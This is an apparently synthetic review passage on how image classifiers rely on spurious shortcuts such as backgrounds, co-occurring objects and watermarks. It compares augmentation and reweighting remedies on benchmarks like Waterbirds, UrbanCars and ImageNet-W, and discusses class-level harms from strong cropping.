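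On Camelyon17 with one rare group, CFKD reduced performance on the worst-performing group. Delzer and Bender could not find the cause, because only a specialist can judge whether an altered tissue image is realistic or what its true label should be. They most want to make such corrections on medical images, so this failure matters more than one on coloured squares would.

The setting also put reweighting at a disadvantage. Last-layer retraining had only 32 images, eight per group, and in most cases the network already classified all of them correctly, so there was almost no loss to learn from. The method normally uses held-out images. On Follicles, which had 93 images per group, last-layer retraining reached an average group accuracy of 82.7%, close to CFKD's 83.9%. The advantage of generated images may therefore be largest when the rare groups are nearly empty.

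The study is not independent, because both of its authors also worked on the earlier CFKD paper. All five CFKD scores match that paper's to the decimal, so they probably come from the same runs, and the new evidence is the versions with one rare group. Some scores for last-layer retraining changed, by up to 9.4 points on Follicles. The study did not test the other two designs.

CFKD gains a lot by not needing group labels, because an automatic tool that groups images by the evidence behind each prediction gave usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. But CFKD was the slowest method, and it needs more computation when there are many classes because each counterfactual changes an image from one class to only one other.

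### What the generator brings with it

An image generator can learn the same spurious correlations as the classifier. *Salient Concept-Aware Generative Data Augmentation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows an example in which an existing method learned a word for "ladybug" from a photograph of one on green leaves. The images it generated were mostly green, whatever background the prompt specified, and lost the ladybug's markings.

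This happens because common ways of summarising an image mix the object with its surroundings. In one example, DINOv2, a large image model, produced very similar summaries of a photograph before and after a fly was removed from it (0.83, where 1 means identical). Zhao and colleagues trained a summary that separates the classes by a wide margin, so that it captures mainly the object. They report that accuracy in long-tailed tests was 6.5% higher on average than with earlier augmentation methods, though accuracy alone doesn't show whether the classifiers relied less on backgrounds.

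Diffusion Driven Balancing also learns its words by textual inversion. It uses a mask to keep the old background in place, but when a mask meant for the hair also covers the face, Stable Diffusion repaints the face too. Yazdan Parast and colleagues therefore prefer example images from the rare groups, so that a mistake at least tends to produce a missing combination of class and attribute. The method also discarded 299 of the 400 dog photographs it tried to turn into cats, many because the dog was tiny or absent.

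A biased generator can still be useful. Delzer and Bender trained CFKD's diffusion model on the same unbalanced images as the classifier, and it produced enough rare combinations to help on most datasets. CFKD's search steers the generator towards changes that are rare in the training images.

Generated images may also contain traces of how they were made, such as unusual textures, that a network can detect. Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, warn that mixing them with real photographs can create a new shortcut. Suppose that nearly all the waterbirds on land are generated and all the landbirds on land are real. A network can then classify birds on land from these traces, and if it does, it will misclassify a real waterbird in a forest. They propose training first on a balanced set of generated images and then on real images only.

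Diffusion Driven Balancing is exposed to this problem because it adds generated images mainly to the rare groups, and its pruning does not check them for traces. However, none of the Waterbirds test images contain traces, so a network that depended mainly on them could not have reached a worst-group accuracy near 90%. Yadav and colleagues' method is safer in this respect because it gives birds of both classes the same four generated backgrounds.

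Large generators also bring in outside knowledge that reweighting cannot use. Stable Diffusion, for example, has learned from a vast range of pictures, probably including many waterbirds on land. Even so, training on generated images does not always work better than reweighting existing ones. In *Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2024) took training images that a classifier got wrong, kept the region that misled it and used Stable Diffusion to repaint the rest. They compared this with repainting the whole image, and with Just Train Twice, which only gives misclassified photographs more weight. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

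| Training | MetaShift | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.2 | 68.8 | 45.6 |
| Whole image repainted | 68.8 | 73.5 | 64.5 |
| Misleading region kept | 75.3 | 77.9 | 69.6 |
| Just Train Twice | 66.2 | 86.4 | 81.5 |
| Just Train Twice, misleading region kept | 78.4 | 88.3 | 82.5 |

Keeping the misleading region added 4 to 7 points to the gain from repainting alone, so it matters which part of the image changes. On Waterbirds and CelebA, giving the original photographs more weight worked much better than generating new ones, and combining the two added only 1 to 2 points. On MetaShift, where the test setting is missing from the training photographs, adding generated images brought 12 points.

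## Several shortcuts at once: UrbanCars and unequal effects across classes

Most of the tests so far planted a single shortcut, such as the background in Waterbirds. Real photographs contain many cues, and a classifier that stops using one may rely more on another. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) named this problem after the fairground game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up, and built two benchmarks to measure it.

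### Two shortcuts in one picture

The first benchmark, UrbanCars, divides cars into two classes, urban (such as sedans and hatchbacks) and country (such as trucks and vans). Li and colleagues pasted each car onto a scene and placed a second object to its right. In the training set, 95% of urban cars have an urban background, such as an alley, and 95% have an urban object beside them, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars have country backgrounds and country objects, such as cows, at the same rates. Background and object are independent within each class.

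The supplement to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) lists 4,000 UrbanCars training images per class, so the classes are balanced. In each class, about 3,610 images have the usual background and object, 190 have an unusual background but the usual object, 190 have an unusual object but the usual background, and 10 have an unusual background and object.

To measure reliance on each shortcut, Li and colleagues first average accuracy across groups, weighting each group by its share of the training data. They then calculate how far accuracy falls below that average on images with only an unusual background, with only an unusual object, and with both. Worst-group accuracy usually reflects only the images with both, so it could miss a shift from one shortcut to the other.

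With standard training, average accuracy was 97.6%. It dropped by 15.3 points when only the background was unusual, by 11.2 points when only the object was unusual, and by 69.2 points when both were.

The odds from the tractor example explain why the last drop is so large. Each attribute favours its usual class by 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1. When an urban car is on a country road beside a fire hydrant, the two attributes cancel out and the classification depends on the car's shape. If a cow replaces the hydrant, the attributes together favour "country car" by 361 to 1. The next table gives the odds for the correct class if the shape favours it by 5 to 1; the classifier is right when these odds are above 1.

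| Image | Uses both shortcuts | Ignores background | Ignores object | Ignores both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attributes usual | 1,805 | 95 | 95 | 5 |
| Only background unusual | 5 | 95 | 0.26 | 5 |
| Only object unusual | 5 | 0.26 | 95 | 5 |
| Both unusual | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 5 |

Once a classifier ignores the background but no other shortcut, it misclassifies cars with unusual objects that it used to classify correctly. This happens because it has lost the background cue that outweighed the misleading object, not because it relies on the object more than before.

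### Which methods moved the problem

The next table shows results for methods that use no attribute labels in training. AugMix blends several altered copies of an image. All drops are in percentage points, and a negative drop means accuracy was above average.

| Training | Average accuracy | Drop, unusual background | Drop, unusual object | Drop, both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
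| CutMix | 96.6 | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |
| Mixup | 98.3 | 12.6 | 9.3 | 61.8 |
| AugMix | 98.2 | 10.3 | 12.1 | 70.2 |
| Factual and counterfactual copies | 96.8 | 16.0 | −0.4 | 19.4 |
| Just Train Twice, after one epoch | 95.9 | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, after two epochs | 94.6 | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| Last-layer ensemble | 96.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

CutMix shows the clearest trade-off, more than halving the drop for unusual objects but tripling the drop for unusual backgrounds. This may be because a pasted rectangle can cover a hydrant completely but nearly always leaves some of the background visible. CutMix had also increased reliance on backgrounds in the Background Challenge.

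Some of the other trade-offs are too small to be meaningful. Li and colleagues report that Chang and colleagues' method, which uses factual and counterfactual copies, worsens reliance on the background. The change is from 15.3 to 16.0 points, which amounts to about one image, because only the background is unusual in about 125 of the 500 test images. Mixup reduced all three drops slightly.

Just Train Twice, which trains a second network on data that repeats the images a briefly trained first network misclassified, switched between shortcuts depending on when the first network stopped training. After one epoch, the first network's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%, so its mistakes were mostly cars on unusual backgrounds. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. Methods that infer minority images from early mistakes therefore identify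 different minority groups depending on how long the first network trains.

Attribute labels produced the largest trade-offs when they covered only one of the shortcuts.

| Method | Attributes labelled | Average accuracy | Drop, unusual background | Drop, unusual object | Drop, both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0 | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7 | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
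| Group DRO | Both | 91.6 | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Groups subsampled | Background | 92.6 | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Groups subsampled | Object | 93.1 | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Groups subsampled | Both | 71.1 | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |

Labelling both attributes reduced all three drops, but average accuracy fell to 71.1%. Subsampling to equal groups leaves about 10 images in each of the eight groups, or 80 of the original 8,000.

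Both methods did better than standard training on images where both attributes were unusual, even when only one attribute was labelled. With background labels, group DRO raised accuracy on these images from about 29% to 39.5%. The harm occurred on images with only one unusual attribute, as in the table of odds.

### A watermark in ImageNet

The second benchmark, ImageNet-W, tests a shortcut that Li and colleagues found in ImageNet. Many training images in the class "carton" (cardboard boxes) carry a Chinese watermark, but no carton images in the validation set do. ImageNet-W adds a similar transparent watermark to every validation image. This reduced a standard ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points. CLIP, without training on ImageNet, also gained 12 to 16 points on cartons. It probably learned the shortcut in a similar way, since Li and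 colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, one of the web collections used to train versions of CLIP.

They combined this test with existing ones for texture and background, and retrained only the last layer with different augmentations. Smaller numbers mean less reliance on the shortcut.

| Augmentation | Watermark: overall drop | Watermark: rise for cartons | Texture: drop | Background: BG-Gap |
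|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| Watermarks added | 5.8 | 14 | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| Textures changed | 25.9 | 36 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| Backgrounds changed | 25.0 | 36 | 68.4 | 4.7 |
| All three, one last layer | 6.7 | 18 | 66.8 | 5.1 |
| All three, last-layer ensemble | 6.2 | 10 | 61.0 | 3.8 |

Each augmentation mainly helped with its own shortcut, but the evidence that it worsened the others is weak. The validation set has only 50 carton images, so a rise of 36 points instead of 30 means three more images, and most of the other increases are half a point or less. UrbanCars provides much stronger evidence of a trade-off.

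### Last-layer ensembling

Li and colleagues' remedy is last-layer ensembling, which uses a separate augmentation for each shortcut. They argue that a single layer may struggle to learn from all the altered images, because an augmentation aimed at one shortcut can make another more prominent. For example, changing a picture's texture can make its watermark stand out.

The method therefore trains several last layers on the same features, one on the original images and one on each kind of altered image. Another small classifier learns to recognise which alteration an image has, and at test time its predictions set the weight of each last layer's scores. If an image has an odd texture, the layer trained on altered textures gets the most weight.

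The training images don't need attribute labels, but someone must know what all the shortcuts are and have an augmentation that changes each one. For UrbanCars, Li and colleagues swapped backgrounds and objects between the classes. They also used worst-group accuracy on validation images to decide when to stop training, and measuring it requires labels for both attributes.

The ensemble may matter less than covering every shortcut. On ImageNet, a single last layer trained with all three augmentations improved on standard training in all four columns of the table. The ensemble did better than the single layer, but only with the classifier that weights the layers. Averaging the layers' scores instead left a watermark drop of 17.8 points, compared with 6.2 for the full method.

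### When removing one shortcut hurts

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, proves when this trade-off occurs in a simple linear model whose attributes are independent within each class. The strength of a cue that matches the class with probability u is its log-odds, s = log(u/(1 − u)). For a group of images whose shape is typical of their class, the margin is

M = s_shape + Σ (strengths of usual attributes) − Σ (strengths of unusual attributes)

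The sums include only attributes that the augmentation does not change, and the classifier is right when the margin M is above zero. Augmentation that fully randomises an attribute removes its term, which raises the margin for groups where the attribute was unusual and lowers it by s for groups where it was usual. The classifier becomes wrong on a group of the second kind if M was between 0 and s before the augmentation.

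Images in which every remaining attribute is unusual have the lowest margin. Removing any term raises that margin, so worst-group accuracy never falls as augmentation covers more shortcuts. Augmentation doesn't always have to cover them all. In the UrbanCars example, once either shortcut was gone, a shape that favoured the correct class by more than 19 to 1 would be enough to outweigh the other.

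Alavi tested these predictions on real bird photographs with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. The table gives accuracy.

| Attributes changed in training | Only background unusual | Only watermark unusual | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 91.9 | 97.3 | 66.5 |
| Background | – | 93.5 | 93.4 |
| Watermark | 86.2 | – | 85.8 |
| Both | – | – | 98.2 |

Changing one attribute lowered accuracy by 4 to 6 points on images where only the other attribute was unusual, while worst-group accuracy rose by at least 19 points. The harm can be much greater with more shortcuts. In a cat-versus-dog classification test with eight planted cues, covering four of them lowered accuracy by 42 points on images where only some of the other four were unusual.

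On UrbanCars, exact swaps of both attributes raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 94.1%, compared with 80.5% for group DRO with labels. When a generative model made the edits, worst-group accuracy reached only 72.0%. Many generated edits did not change the shortcut they targeted.

Some edits also change the object but keep the old label, and class imbalance makes these mistakes more harmful. Suppose augmentation covers every shortcut, but 10% of the edited pictures show a harvester labelled "tractor" or the reverse. Even a clear shape then favours the correct class by only 9 to 1. If there are nine times as many tractors as harvesters, the class ratio cancels out the evidence from a harvester's shape. The share of bad edits must therefore stay below the rare class's share of the data.

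Alavi initially left this out and predicted that training on the bird photographs would tolerate up to 50% bad edits with both shortcuts covered. Accuracy broke down at about 20%, close to the 21% share of the rarer class. Alavi corrected the formula after the experiment, so the new version still needs to be tested.

### Results that contradict the trade-off

Removing one shortcut doesn't always make the classifier worse at handling the other. Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *GRIT*, worked with fixed CLIP features for UrbanCars and 256 pairs of images that differed only in background or only in the second object. If δ_j is the difference between the features of pair j, the method computes

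Σ = (1/k) Σ_j δ_j δ_jᵀ

for k pairs, finds the directions in which the differences vary most, and deletes those directions from the features before fitting a classifier. The table gives accuracy.

| Pairs | Only background unusual | Only object unusual | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 76.0 | 20.4 |
| 256 with different backgrounds | 88.5 | 68.4 | 56.7 |
| 256 with different objects | 53.9 | 94.1 | 43.8 |
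| 128 of each | 79.1 | 85.1 | 71.9 |

Pairs with different backgrounds produced the expected trade-off, but pairs with different objects improved accuracy on both kinds of image. This may be because CLIP represents the two attributes in overlapping directions, so deleting one also deletes part of the other. Alavi's model gives each attribute a separate feature, so this can't happen in that model.

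Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, found signs of such an overlap. In CLIP, the directions derived from descriptions of the two shortcuts had a cosine similarity of 0.58, where 0 would mean no overlap. They think this is why correcting CLIP with descriptions can fail. An ordinary linear classifier on CLIP's features reached 38.7% accuracy on the worst group with both attributes unusual. PRISM, which removes attributes named by a language model, reached 3.2%, and only 17.7% when given the correct attributes. A correction that targets the right shortcuts can therefore still fail if it also removes evidence about the car.

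Their own method uses neither attribute labels nor descriptions. They noticed that images of urban and country cars with very similar CLIP features usually share a shortcut. Among the most similar pairs from different classes, 94.8% had the same background, the same kind of object or both, compared with 18.1% of all pairs from different classes. The method learns a linear map of the features that pushes these similar pairs apart and pulls dissimilar cars of the same class together.

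Accuracy rose to 81.2% on the worst group with both attributes unusual, from 68.6% to 85.2% on the worst group with an unusual background, and from 65.3% to 83.6% on the worst group with an unusual object, so there was no trade-off. Pushing pairs apart without pulling others together reached only 48.4% in a single run.

Mertia and colleagues then made one class nine times as common as the other. Accuracy on images where both attributes were unusual was 80.6%, compared with 83.9% when the classes were equally common, in the same series of single runs. Each group had about 62 test images, so the difference is two images. The researchers did not retrain the ordinary classifier on the uneven data, and both classifiers gave the classes equal weight, so the test doesn't show how much of the robustness comes from the map.

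Better features may also reduce the need for such corrections. An ordinary linear classifier on DINOv3, a more recent model trained on images alone, reached 80.7% without any correction, and the new method added only 3.2 points.

### Stronger cropping hurts some classes

Augmentation can also shift errors between classes. Random cropping trains a network on a randomly chosen part of each image, and allowing smaller parts makes the augmentation stronger. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and lowered the minimum crop size from 100% of the image to 8%. Average accuracy rose, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46% and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%.

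The harm from cropping can carry over to a new task. Cropping in the original training lowered accuracy on one class from 70% to 30% when the networks were frozen and given a new last layer trained on the species photographs of iNaturalist. Weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, also helped some classes and hurt others.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, traced much of the accuracy loss to ImageNet's labels. Each image has one official label, even if it shows several objects or fits two classes equally well. When they repeated the evaluation and counted every reasonable label as correct, the number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37, and no class lost more than 11 points. In this evaluation, the strongest cropping gave the best accuracy for barn spiders.

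Some of the remaining errors are real, and cropping can cause them by creating a spurious correlation. A crop of a graduate may show only the cap, which has its own class, "mortarboard", but the label stays "academic gown". The network then learns to predict "academic gown" from a cap alone. Among the confusions examined in the most affected classes, about 21% involved objects that often appear together and 53% involved similar objects, such as frying pans and woks. Another 16% involved classes with almost the same meaning, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and 10% involved unrelated classes.

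This explains why an earlier remedy failed when Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping images from the classes that cropping hurt. If the network labels wheels "car" because it was trained on close crops of cars, changing the wheel images doesn't help. Kirichenko and colleagues instead used milder cropping for the classes that the network wrongly predicted more often, such as "car".

| Cropping | All classes | 50 most affected classes | Other 950 |
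|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (at least 60% of the image) | 74.65 | 59.11 | 75.47 |
| Strong (at least 8%) | 76.79 | 53.93 | 77.99 |
| Strong, but none for the classes it hurts | 76.11 | 43.02 | 77.85 |
| Strong, but milder for 50 classes that attract errors | 76.68 | 56.34 | 77.75 |

The table also shows how an average hides the damage. Strong cropping cost the 50 most affected classes 5.2 points, but they make up only a twentieth of the total, so this lowered the average by just 0.26. The other classes gained 2.5 points each on average, and overall accuracy rose by 2.1. Anyone choosing an augmentation by average accuracy would pick the strong version without noticing the loss. (The 50 classes were those with the largest drops, so chance may exaggerate the loss somewhat.)

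Augmentation may be especially harmful to rare classes. ImageNet is nearly balanced, but 104 of its classes have fewer training images than the rest, and 21% of these were among the most affected. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that when cropping makes two classes look alike, the one with fewer images is more likely to lose accuracy. They recommend training a second network with milder augmentation and comparing the two networks' false negatives and false positives for each class.

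Accuracy for each class can still hide differences between backgrounds. Chiu, Chen and Ma (2022), in *Better May Not Be Fairer*, labelled the background colour of all 20,000 test images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Networks that classified more than 90% of a class correctly could do much worse on images of that class with certain background colours, and common augmentations did not remove these differences.
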